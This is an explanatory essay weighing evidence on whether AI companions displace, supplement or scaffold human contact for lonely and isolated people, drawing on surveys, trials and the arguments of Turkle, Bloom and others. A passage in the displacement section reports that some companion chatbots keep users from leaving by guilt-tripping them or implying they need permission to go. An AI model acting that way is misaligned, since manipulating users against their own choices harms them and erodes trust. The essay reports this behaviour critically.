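# Does AI companionship displace or supplement human contact for isolated people?

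## What it means to displace or supplement human contact

AI companions are chatbots, robots and voice devices that people use for company or emotional support. Companies design some of them only for this purpose, including Replika, a chatbot, and Character.AI, a platform where users talk to personas that they or other users have written. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts as a companion when someone uses it as one. Care providers and technology firms offer these products to people who have little human company, and researchers disagree about the effect. Some think AI companions replace contact with other people. Others think they fill time that people would otherwise spend alone, or that they can help isolated people reconnect with others.

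The disagreement is hard to settle partly because feeling less lonely, having more relationships and spending more time with people are different outcomes, and many studies measure only one of them.

### Loneliness and isolation

In *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of enough connections. WHO estimates that one in six people worldwide is lonely, and that isolation affects up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents.

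Loneliness and isolation can occur separately, as two invented cases show. A widow of 78 moves in with her son's family and eats with four people every evening, but she is lonely because the man she confided in for fifty years is dead and nobody has taken his place. A retired surveyor is isolated. He lives alone, has no children, rings his sister on Sundays and otherwise talks mainly to shop staff, but he likes living this way and doesn't feel lonely.

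People who are only isolated or only lonely are more common than people who are both. In *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, Menec, Newall and colleagues (2020) sorted about 30,000 Canadians aged 45 to 85 by how often they felt lonely and by signs of isolation such as living alone or rarely seeing friends. Of these, 15.6% were isolated but not lonely, 6.7% were lonely but not isolated, and 3.0% were both. In another population study, *Predictive factors and risk and protection groups for loneliness in older adults*, 80% of those living alone did not feel lonely.

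In *Socioeconomic correlates of social asymmetry in English older adults*, Calvey, Laurence and McHugh Power (2026) studied the mismatch between isolation and loneliness in 8,164 people aged 60 and over. They caution against assuming that isolated people who feel little loneliness are resilient, since they may only like solitude or have modest expectations. They also found that people who rented social housing or lived in the most deprived areas tended to be lonelier than their isolation alone would suggest.

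### How researchers measure them

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers measure it by asking people about it, and the standard questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items and gives a score from 20 to 80. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (Russell, 1996) found it reliable, with a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart. Large surveys usually use a three-item version, on which people rate how often they feel left out, feel isolated from others, and lack companionship. Each answer is scored from 1 to 3, for a total between 3 and 9.

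None of the three items contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. *Single-item versus scale* (Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compared the three-item version with one direct question about feeling lonely. The two measures classified 19% of the 43,235 Canadians in the study differently. The item on companionship poses another problem for research on AI, because someone who has begun talking to a chatbot every evening might truthfully answer that they hardly ever lack companionship, even if they have met no one new.

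The Lubben scale, a common measure of isolation in older people, has six questions, three about relatives and three about friends. For each group, respondents report how many people they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help (*Relationships between Loneliness and Occupational Dysfunction in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*). Scores run from 0 to 30, and a University of Miami scoring guide treats anything below 12 as a high risk of isolation. *Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben Social Network Scale* (Lubben, Blozik and colleagues, 2006) tested the six-question scale on older people living at home and classed 20% of the Hamburg sample as at risk, 15% in London and 11% in Solothurn, Switzerland.

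The Lubben scale, however, is slow to register changes in contact. A daughter who used to visit every week and now visits once a month still counts as one relative seen at least monthly. A trial that lasts a few weeks therefore needs a finer measure, usually hours spent with people or the number of people met, which participants report in a diary or a short daily survey. One weakness of measuring hours is that an hour of being listened to counts the same as an hour of watching television together.

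Because these measures run over different ranges, researchers often express a result as a standardised effect. They take the difference between two groups and divide it by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores from person to person:

d = (average with the companion − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Relative to the one-day group, loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations and in-person contact rose by 0.18. A fall of 0.10 moves an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. In the English sample that Calvey and colleagues studied, the standard deviation on the three-item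 scale was about 1.5 points, so the fall equals about 0.15 points, as if one person in seven had moved one step on one question. That is a small change for any one person. The participants also used AI mostly for work, and the researchers did not select them for being isolated.

Surveys report similar-looking numbers, often written as beta, that have a different meaning. If the researchers have standardised both variables, a beta of −0.10 between AI use and well-being means that people whose use is one standard deviation higher have, on average, well-being a tenth of a standard deviation lower. It doesn't show which came first or whether a third factor affects both.

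### Counterfactual contact

Whether an AI companion displaces a person's human contact depends on how that contact compares with their counterfactual contact, meaning the human contact they would have had without the companion. *Displacement* means that the person has less or worse human contact than this. *Supplement* means that the companion adds company and leaves human contact as it would have been. *Scaffolding* means that the companion leads to more or better human contact than the person would otherwise have had.

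Whether a companion displaces or supplements human contact depends on how much contact the person would have had without it. Suppose a man who spends five hours a week with people starts talking to a companion for seven hours a week. If he would otherwise have stayed at five hours with people, then four hours six months later shows displacement, five a supplement and six scaffolding. But if his closest friend moved away that spring and he would have dropped to three hours, even four shows scaffolding. If he was recovering from a hip operation when he began and would have returned to seven hours, even six shows displacement.

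| Hours with people after six months | Would have had 5 without the companion | Would have had 3 | Would have had 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | displacement (−1) | scaffolding (+1) | displacement (−3) |
| 5 | supplement (0) | scaffolding (+2) | displacement (−2) |
| 6 | scaffolding (+1) | scaffolding (+3) | displacement (−1) |

This sum excludes the seven hours with the companion, which may have come out of television or sleep. Counting hours can also miss displacement. He could see his sister for as long as before but tell her much less, because he has already told the chatbot. Researchers would detect this only by asking about the quality of the contact. The sister also loses something. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) calls this a second-order effect, since one person's withdrawal reduces the company available to others.

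Nobody can observe how much human contact a person with an AI companion would have had without it. Researchers estimate this by randomly assigning similar people to have a companion or not, and the estimate is only as good as the comparison group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) identifies a four-week trial and a twelve-month panel as the strongest work suggesting that companions substitute for people or erode social skills, but notes that neither includes a control group without AI. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already had it.

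An isolated woman might have half an hour of human contact a week, most of it with a delivery driver. An AI companion can displace at most that half hour, so a before-and-after count will find almost no displacement whatever happens. But she could also lose contact she does not have yet. Suppose that without the companion she would have grown miserable enough by March to try a lunch club, and would have ended up with two and a half hours of contact a week. With the companion, her evenings are bearable and she never goes. The count would show half an hour both before and after, and miss the two hours a week she would have gained.

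Whether this happens often is an empirical question, and Menec and colleagues provide some background. They cite the psychologist John Cacioppo's argument that loneliness, like physical pain, is a signal, and that it pushes people to look for company. Their own figures are consistent with this. About two thirds of lonely people wanted to take part in more social activities, compared with 49% of those who were isolated but not lonely and 47% of those who were neither. A companion that relieved loneliness and changed nothing else would, in effect, move a person from the first group into one where only about half want more social activities. But the figures compare different people at one point in time, so they do not show that relieving loneliness makes anyone stop looking for company.

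People who want company also cannot always get it. Among Canadians who were both isolated and lonely, 22% lived on a household income under $20,000 a year, compared with 2% of those who were neither, and the share who had some difficulty with everyday tasks was nearly three times as high. Someone who cannot afford the bus or manage the steps may never have been able to go to a lunch club, in which case an AI companion has not displaced any human contact.

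### Why a fall in loneliness does not settle it

The man with five hours of human contact had no other company. If he drops to four hours with people and adds seven with the companion, he has eleven hours of company in total and may well feel less lonely. A trial could then correctly record either a success, if it used only the UCLA Loneliness Scale, or a harm, if it counted only his hours with people.

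How much a lost hour of human contact matters depends on what contact provides besides relief from loneliness. Menec and colleagues found that people who were isolated but not lonely reported less affection and less practical help than people who were neither. Practical help included having someone to help if they were confined to bed, and a chatbot cannot do physical tasks such as fetching a prescription. Distress, however, was linked far more to loneliness than to isolation. Eighteen months after the first interview, 33% of the lonely-only group were highly distressed, compared with 13% of the isolated-only group. The isolated-only figure was slightly higher than that for people who were neither, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for health and background. Relief from loneliness is therefore a real benefit, but it has to be weighed separately from what happens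 to human contact.

### The same argument about the internet

Psychologists had much of this debate about the internet in the 1990s. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people were using the internet largely to communicate.

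In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues returned to 208 of the original participants after three years and found that the harms had dissipated. They also surveyed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Among them, internet use was mostly associated with more social involvement and better well-being. But the results followed a "rich get richer" pattern, in which extraverts and people with plenty of support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with little support did worse. This result is the important one for isolated people, because the favourable average hid worse outcomes among those with little support.

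*Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) sets out two hypotheses. The displacement hypothesis holds that talking online takes time from existing friends and so makes those friendships worse. The stimulation hypothesis holds that it leads to more time with the same friends and to better friendships. The paper's Dutch data favoured stimulation, since teenagers who communicated more online also reported better friendships and more time with those friends (summarised by the Association for Psychological Science in *Technology in Context*). *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2009) notes that several studies from the 1990s had suggested harm, while recent ones tended to report the opposite. Both the users and their uses of the internet had changed in the meantime, as Dutch teenagers in 2007 were messaging classmates,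 whereas a newcomer in 1995 had few friends online to write to.

Early findings about AI companions could become outdated just as quickly. But messaging stimulated friendships because the friend at the other end could suggest meeting in person. An AI companion has no person at the other end, so if it increases human contact, it must do so in another way, such as by giving users practice or confidence, or by suggesting that they call someone.

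### How many people use AI for company

Using AI for companionship is already common. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to a product designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to use AI in these ways. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports of AI companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers.

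Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on how it is measured. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Asked to pick one main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Counting messages instead of people gives a much lower figure. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. It seems that a great many people occasionally turn to AI for company, and far fewer do so every day.

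The UK figure covers adults whether or not they are isolated. Character.AI users with fewer close relatives and friends were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the platform.

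## The case that AI companions displace human contact

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has written about people's relationships with computers since the 1980s and is a long-standing critic of artificial company. She told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that people first talked to each other, then talked to each other through machines, and now talk to the machines themselves. Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is more favourable. Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) quotes him as writing that AI companions can be better company than many real people, which is part of what worries him.

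Turkle, Bloom and a group at Stanford University describe five ways an AI companion could reduce human contact. These could operate together or separately.

### Limited hours

*Living with AI Companions*, which Robert Kraut of the 1998 internet study co-wrote, applies that study's reasoning to chatbots, arguing that the more time and attention people give to AI, the less they may have left for each other. Attention matters as well as time because a man can sit at dinner with his wife while typing to Replika under the table.

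How much contact a person loses depends on what the companion replaces. A woman with 40 free hours a week might spend eight of them with other people and start talking to a companion for five. If those five hours came evenly out of everything she does, each activity would shrink by an eighth, and she would lose one hour with people. An isolated man with the same free time and companion use, but only two hours of company, would lose fifteen minutes. Both would lose the same share of their contact, though the man might lose his phone call to his brother.

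Time with AI companions could come disproportionately from time with other people, because companions suit the moments when someone wants to talk. They also work best with one person. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, which offers hypotheses for others to test, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems often struggle with several people at once. If a companion cannot tell people apart or remember each of them, they will enjoy it most when alone, whereas friends can watch television together.

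Some companions also make it hard to end a conversation. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis of how popular companions respond when a user says goodbye. Common replies included attempts to make the user feel guilty and hints that the user would miss something, and some implied that the user needed the chatbot's permission to go. For this reason, Knox and colleagues compare having a companion both with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion that keeps a user talking until midnight can do harm even if the user is better off with it than with no companion.

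If AI companions displaced human contact only by taking up time, daily diaries would show contact falling on days when companion use rises and recovering as soon as the use stops. An hour of solitaire would also reduce human contact as much as an hour with Replika.

But much of the time people spend with AI companions may come from hours they already spend alone. In Big Think's *The psychology of solitude, perversion, and AI companionship*, Bloom follows the writer Derek Thompson in arguing that Americans spend far more time alone than they used to, but that there is little evidence they are lonelier. Bloom attributes the extra time alone to better televisions, streaming and home-delivered meals. Someone who talks to a chatbot at eleven at night would probably otherwise have watched a film. General assistants might even free up time to see other people by speeding up work. Zhao and colleagues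 consider this possibility, though their participants did not work noticeably longer when they gave up AI.

This objection carries most weight for isolated people, because nearly all their free hours are solitary to begin with.

### Relief from loneliness

Bloom argues in a July 2025 *New Yorker* essay that the discomfort of loneliness motivates people to connect with others, and that "we may not like what we become without it" (summarised for the University of Toronto's psychology department in Pereira, 2025, *In the News*). He calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul". Just as a toothache gets people to the dentist, he thinks, loneliness gets them to message a friend or try a dating app. It also makes them work harder at the relationships they already have, for instance by controlling their moods and taking a real interest in others.

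The argument draws on psychology that predates chatbots, including Cacioppo's comparison of loneliness with physical pain. In 1995, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people have a need to belong, which can be satisfied, like the need for food. In their account, people with enough close relationships put less effort into finding more, which they called satiation, and a new relationship can to some extent replace a lost one, which they called substitution. They were writing about human relationships, but if talking to an AI companion even partly satisfies this need, a lonely person who does it every evening may stop looking for anyone else.

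In 2005, Wendi Gardner and colleagues named this kind of partial relief "social snacking". People who cannot be with others partly satisfy their need for contact by looking at photographs of them or rereading their messages. A chatbot would satisfy that need much more than a photograph does, because it replies and can always continue the conversation.

To test this argument, researchers would need to follow people day to day. Suppose a woman feels equally lonely on two Tuesdays but talks to her companion on only one of them. If Bloom is right, she should be less likely after that Tuesday to call a friend or accept an invitation. She should also be slower to apologise after a quarrel, an effect that counting hours of contact would not capture. The people who get the most relief from a companion should also lose the most human contact. If they do, a large fall in loneliness in a trial would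 be a benefit but also a warning that participants may be losing human contact.

Gardner's idea also suggests an objection. People have snacks to keep going until a meal, and someone who has had a calming conversation at four o'clock may be in a better state to go out at seven. Turkle's account of the pandemic suggests that substitutes don't easily remove the desire for human contact. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, the new preface to her 2015 book, she recalls that people then had all the time in the world to communicate through machines, "but more than anything, we missed each other". However, the chatbots of 2020 were much weaker than today's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

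A more serious difficulty is that severe loneliness often makes people withdraw. In 2010 Cacioppo himself, with Louise Hawkley, described how lonely people become watchful for rejection, expect conversations to go badly and remember the ones that did. Their guarded behaviour then puts other people off, which seems to confirm the fear. Someone caught in this cycle feels the pain of loneliness without being moved to seek company. Relieving that pain might remove an obstacle to human contact, which is the opposite of the effect Bloom describes.

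Bloom accepts that the signal does not help someone who cannot act on it. His example in Nautilus is an 80-year-old with dementia who repeats themselves and gets no visits from relatives. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, and Bloom asks what could be better. He worries much more about the young, who have friends to make and time to learn from failed attempts. His argument therefore fits best when loneliness is fairly new and the person has somewhere to meet people, as with a recently widowed man who lives near a lunch club. Many isolated people are not in that position.

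### People come to seem demanding

Turkle's main concern is that AI companions change what people expect of each other. A chatbot is always available and needs nothing in return, while a friend gets tired, disagrees, and has troubles of her own to talk about. Turkle told NPR, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that a chatbot "offers the illusion of intimacy without the demands". She argues that with enough use, people apply the chatbot's standard to everyone else: "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver" (Hayes, 2026, *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*).

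Turkle sees this as the latest step in a long retreat. Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) reports that the remark she hears most often in her research is "I'd rather text than talk". She says people feel less vulnerable in text, and argues that talking to a machine lowers the risk further. She calls what people avoid in this way friction, and thinks they need it, because dealing with someone who is different and pushes back is how they learn to understand others and settle disagreements. Bloom agrees, and told Nautilus that people benefit from friends who disagree with them and don't listen to every story.

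Turkle thinks children have the most to lose. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, retells a case from Turkle's 2026 book of the same name. An eight-year-old in Chicago talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and regards them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone. Turkle fears that children who grow up with such a companion "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity".

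Knox and colleagues note that users can end the relationship whenever they like, rewind a companion to an earlier state or edit its memories. They suggest that people who grow used to this control may become worse at friendships between equals. They also consider the possibility that companions will one day offer healthier relationships than people do, which could make human relationships seem needlessly burdensome. Bloom told Big Think that people already tend to rate an AI as the better listener in short exchanges when they do not know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI.

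If companions change expectations in this way, users should start to find their friends harder work even though the friends have not changed. The friends might notice a difference too, perhaps because the user asks fewer questions about them. Someone who deletes the app regains the time they spent on it immediately, but their habit of expecting undivided attention should take longer to fade. Experiments with flattering chatbots have begun to test parts of this argument.

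Turkle's evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation, which cannot easily show whether disappointment with people came before or after the chatbot. For some users it clearly came first, the reverse of the order Turkle describes. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026) describes Sara Megan Kay, who spent years failing to get what she needed from the people in her life before she found Replika in 2021. She doubts that most people would choose AI over human connection, and says of users like herself, "We're lonely, not stupid." But she speaks only for users who have thought about that choice, and someone whose standards have slowly shifted might not notice.

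People also get undemanding company from dogs, which don't argue, and from therapists, who listen without expecting a turn. Yet people with dogs or therapists do not usually conclude that their friends are too much trouble. An AI companion might differ because it is available all day and imitates a friend closely enough that people compare the two. Turkle's argument depends on whether these differences are enough to change how people judge each other.

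AI companions clearly attract people. In June 2024, Turkle demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice mode at a college reunion, where many of her classmates had lost partners or were ill. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone, but over the following days her classmates asked her to help put the voice mode on their phones.

### Practical questions

AI can reduce a person's human contact even if they never use it for company. A retired man with a dripping tap used to ask his neighbour, who lent him a spanner and told him about her hip operation. The next month she asked him to feed her cat. Now he sends a photo of the tap to a general AI assistant, which gives him better advice about which washer to buy, but he doesn't have a conversation with his neighbour.

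Zhao and colleagues argue that general AI assistants displace human contact. They observe that choosing a product or looking for ideas at work gives people a reason to talk, even though neither is a social activity. Even when someone could help, AI is more convenient and spares the user the awkwardness of asking. They cite earlier research in which brief, ordinary exchanges with other people added to feelings of belonging and happiness. During two weeks without AI, some of their participants asked relatives for recipes and talked through ideas with colleagues.

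Losses of this kind should differ from those that Turkle and Bloom describe, and should appear among people who use AI only for work and errands. The number of people someone speaks to should fall more than the time they spend with others, and they should lose touch with acquaintances before close friends. The Lubben scale would miss much of this because it doesn't count acquaintances such as pharmacists and hardware shop staff.

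Search engines already answered most questions about taps and recipes before ChatGPT existed, so AI may have little human contact left to displace. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies also let people manage alone, but reply that AI does so across a much wider range of tasks. We can also easily overestimate how often people would have asked someone else without AI. Only 7.7% of the participants' written answers explicitly mentioned turning to someone in place of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Some questions are so embarrassing that people who couldn't ask a machine wouldn't ask anyone.

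An isolated person with no neighbour to ask loses no human contact by asking a chatbot. But for other isolated people, errands and small requests may be most of the human contact they have, so each one that AI takes over would remove a large part of the week's conversation.

### What other people lose

When a user talks to an AI companion instead of ringing a friend, the friend loses a conversation too. *Living with AI Companions* contrasts chatbots with telephones and social media, which also take up people's time but connect them to other people.

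A survey of companion users counts only part of the lost human contact. If a user spends two fewer hours a week with a friend, the survey records her two lost hours but not her friend's. The undercount can be larger for group activities. Suppose four people play cards for three hours every Thursday, and the game ends because one of them starts staying in with a companion. The survey records that person's three lost hours but misses the nine lost by the other players. Any of those three might be isolated, even if they have never used a chatbot.

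*Living with AI Companions* extends the argument to whole communities, drawing on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who wrote in 2000 that taking part in social life sustains networks, reciprocity and trust. If enough people withdraw a little, these could weaken for everyone. Knox and colleagues add that people who hear less from each other may know less about each other's suffering, and so be less inclined to help.

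Researchers could test whether displacement also affects people who don't use AI companions. If it does, non-users whose friends and relatives have started using companions should have less human contact, and perhaps be lonelier, than similar non-users whose friends and relatives have not. A trial could offer companions in some streets or housing schemes and not others, then survey all the residents. The Stanford researchers surveyed only users, and they suggest that wider effects may follow if displacement adds up across many relationships.

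When someone turns to a chatbot instead of other people, those people may not end up with less company overall, because friends who lose one companion at cards can find another. Fewer calls also aren't always a loss to the person who receives them. A daughter whose anxious father rings six times a day may be glad if a chatbot takes four of the calls, and may be more patient during the other two. Researchers would have to ask these people whether they have lost anything, as well as count their hours of contact.

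Turkle also describes a loss that users do not choose. She told Laine Perfas that governments are cutting money for therapy, social support and social work, while technology companies offer chatbots as the answer to the shortage. She asked where this leaves a person who has no community services and can only "sit alone talking to something that really isn't there".

Paid staff and volunteers may provide much of the contact that isolated people have, so losing their visits could matter a great deal. A council that hands out talking devices and then ends its home visits has displaced human contact, even if every resident would have preferred to keep both. A critic could reply that some councils would have ended the visits anyway, in which case the device displaced nothing. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare the visiting budgets of councils that bought companions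 with those of similar councils that did not.

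## The case that AI companions add to human contact

People defend AI companions for different reasons. Some expect companions to act as scaffolding that leads to more human contact, by giving users something to talk about, a place to rehearse or the confidence to call someone. Others claim only that companions comfort people without changing how much human contact they have. A third argument is that people who have nobody have no human contact for a companion to displace. Evidence that human contact stays the same would support the claim about comfort but count against scaffolding.

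### Something to talk about, rehearsal and confidence

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, worry about the use of robots in elder care, but they also describe how a robot could bring people together. They retell the case of an 84-year-old man living with the after-effects of a stroke, who talked much more to his children once he had Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which gave them all something to talk about. PARO, a robot seal, seems to have had a similar effect among care home residents, and grandchildren may be keener to visit a house with a robot in it.

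A robot can prompt conversation between people only if others are around, and only while it remains interesting. In 2007, the director of a Japanese care home told Reuters that residents had lost interest in ifbot, a talking robot, after about a month. It had spent most of the previous two years in a corner, and stuffed animals were more popular. A chatbot on a phone probably prompts less conversation than a robot dog, since nobody else in the room can see it.

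Some products are designed to involve another person. Knox and colleagues mention Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together, and ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people exchange messages and video calls with their relatives.

Knox and colleagues also suggest that people could practise difficult conversations with a companion. A man who has not spoken to his brother for two years could rehearse and revise an apology. The practice supports human contact if he then rings his brother, but displaces it if apologising to the chatbot eases his guilt enough that he never rings. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School cites a survey that supports both possibilities. The survey, of 1,060 American teenagers, was conducted by Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of media. It found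 that 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction, but a third had chosen a companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation.

De Freitas uses attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their carers, to explain how a companion might give people confidence. In this theory, a mother is a safe haven when her frightened toddler runs to her for comfort, and a secure base when the toddler, once calm, goes off to explore because she knows her mother is there. De Freitas argues that AI companions can be both. He also expects people to form unusually strong attachments to them, because they are always available, respond to the user, affirm what the user feels and do not seem to judge. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users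 felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in the comparison.

If AI companions work as a secure base, their users should become bolder with other people, but there is little evidence that they do. In a six-week trial, college students who used a wellness chatbot felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who received nothing, though this doesn't show that they saw more people there. In a 21-day trial of 183 people, those who chatted with a companion every day had no better relationships at the end than those who played word games, although users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on how they dealt with people. De Freitas considers the secure base the least well supported part of his account, because studies rarely compare companions with other kinds of support.

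The same theory could explain displacement in another way. People want to give comfort as well as receive it, and a companion that appears sad or needy appeals to that impulse, as when some apps answer a goodbye with a guilt-inducing reply. De Freitas suggests that people who care for a companion may have less care left for each other. He thinks this is a particular risk for older people who have lost relatives or pets and have few others to look after. If he is right, users who feel guilty about leaving a companion should lose more human contact than users who get as much comfort from one but don't feel responsible for it.

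### Comfort that leaves human contact unchanged

*In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom and colleagues, defends artificial empathy as a source of comfort. They focus on what an AI's expressions of empathy do for the people who receive them, and leave aside whether an AI can feel anything.

Much of Inzlicht and colleagues' case is that AI expresses empathy well. In one study they cite, health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit with answers from verified doctors, without knowing who had written which. The professionals rated ChatGPT's answers "empathic" or "very empathic" about ten times as often, according to Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*. Other research found that people tell virtual agents things they would keep from a person for fear of being judged, and that they feel as good after confiding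 in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. Inzlicht and colleagues also tested ChatGPT with prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments, and found that its sympathy did not fade with repetition, as people's does, or favour one ethnic or religious group.

This evidence is mostly about how sympathetic the words seem. The professionals were judging replies to other people's questions, and Inzlicht and colleagues agree that researchers now need to ask the recipients. Bloom reports the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett's objection that these contests make people perform like bots. Someone with a frightening diagnosis wants care from people who are part of their life, and a written answer cannot show that kind of care. The evidence also doesn't cover how much time anyone spent with other people, so it cannot establish that comfort from an AI leaves human contact unchanged.

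Inzlicht and colleagues concede that AI companions might not add to human contact. Although they welcome the technology on balance, they share Turkle's concern that its tireless sympathy will make friends seem disappointing, and they think this could worsen the loneliness that the AI was meant to relieve. They also worry that people will leave consoling others to AI and get worse at it, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts both problems. It argues that asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition and may bring unwelcome advice, so people who have a chatbot will stop asking. It also predicts that they will give less sympathy themselves.

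A chatbot's comfort may also be a weaker sign of future support than a friend's. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that sincere empathy is a sign of how close a relationship is and how committed the other person will be in future. A friend who sits up with you after a death has shown that she will probably come next time too. Sympathy that takes no effort to produce is little evidence of future help. A user could feel comforted by a chatbot every night and still have no more reason to expect help in a crisis.

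Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found a pattern that fits this account. They analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used conversational AI socially, and sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI as an object to a small group with an intimate bond. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in people's sense of closeness and care, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The first figure partly reflects the survey's wording, because the questions asked how interacting with the AI affected people's sense of closeness and care. The intimate group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for those who treated the AI as an object. A single survey cannot show whether the bond relieved their loneliness or whether less lonely people bond more easily.

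### The survey of student Replika users

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, asked Replika users how the app had affected their relationships with people. In late 2021 the researchers emailed randomly chosen users and surveyed 1,006 who were students, were at least 18 and had used the app for more than a month. About three quarters lived in the United States. The survey included a standard loneliness scale, a measure of how much support people felt they had, and 13 open questions, including the one about relationships. The researchers sorted the written answers into categories.

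On the loneliness scale, 90% of the students were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. In an earlier survey of American college students, 53% were lonely. Yet 90% of the students also felt they had a medium or high level of social support, so most were lonely but not cut off from other people.

Thirty students volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. In this group, 37% gave answers suggesting that the app had stimulated their human relationships, 13% gave answers suggesting that it had displaced them, and 50% reported neither. Among the other 976 students, the shares were 23%, 8% and 69%. In both groups, about three times as many students reported stimulation as displacement. One student wrote that Replika's advice had helped them cope better with stress in a current relationship.

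These encouraging figures probably overstate the app's benefits. Anyone who had given up on Replika within a month could not take part, and people who liked it may have been more willing to spend an hour writing about it. The students also had to judge how much human contact they would have had without the app, and gains are easier to notice than losses. A student will remember ringing her mother because Replika suggested it, but she cannot remember a call she never made because she had already talked the problem through with the app. Nearly seven in ten students mentioned neither effect, so the true split could be quite different.

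Maples and colleagues measured loneliness only once, and they note that they cannot tell whether loneliness first drew the students to Replika. The app has also changed. In 2021 it combined an early large language model with scripted conversations, some written by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. A current model converses far better, which could make it a better coach or a more complete substitute for human contact.

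### When the alternative is nobody

Some people have no relationships for a chatbot to strengthen or displace. Bloom describes people who have outlived their friends, lost touch with their families or become too blind or immobile to go out. About half of Americans over sixty say they feel lonely, though the figure depends on how the question is worded. The rich can pay for company, but Bloom argues that there isn't enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day. He writes that refusing even to explore AI companionship can begin to feel "almost cruel".

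Someone who has no human contact has none to lose, but a companion could still keep her from gaining it later, as with the woman who never tried the lunch club. To rule out displacement, a defender of the argument has to show that she would have remained without contact if she hadn't had the companion, as well as that she has none now.

Most people also have hours when nobody is available to talk. Bloom once opened ChatGPT after three in the morning, when he couldn't sleep, and found the conversation unexpectedly calming. Even a married man with plenty of friends has no one to talk to at that hour unless he wakes somebody up. Talking to a companion then doesn't displace human contact at the time, although he may have less to tell his wife the next day.

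### The care ethicists' reply

In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged care consultant, argue that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot carer to no carer misrepresents the choice, because a society can decide to pay for human carers. The realistic alternatives include more expensive human care, shorter visits from human carers and a campaign to change government spending. On this view, older people often have nobody because of policies that could be changed.

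Sparrow and Sparrow also expect robots to make the shortage of company worse. A care home could use a lifting robot to give its staff more time with each resident, or it could employ fewer staff. Staff accounted for 75–80% of running costs in Australian homes for people with the greatest needs, so they suspect that managers would cut jobs whatever the robot's designers intended. Even a robot vacuum could do harm if it replaced a human cleaner, who may be the only person a housebound woman talks to all week. On average, older Australians who lived alone spent more than 79% of their waking time by themselves.

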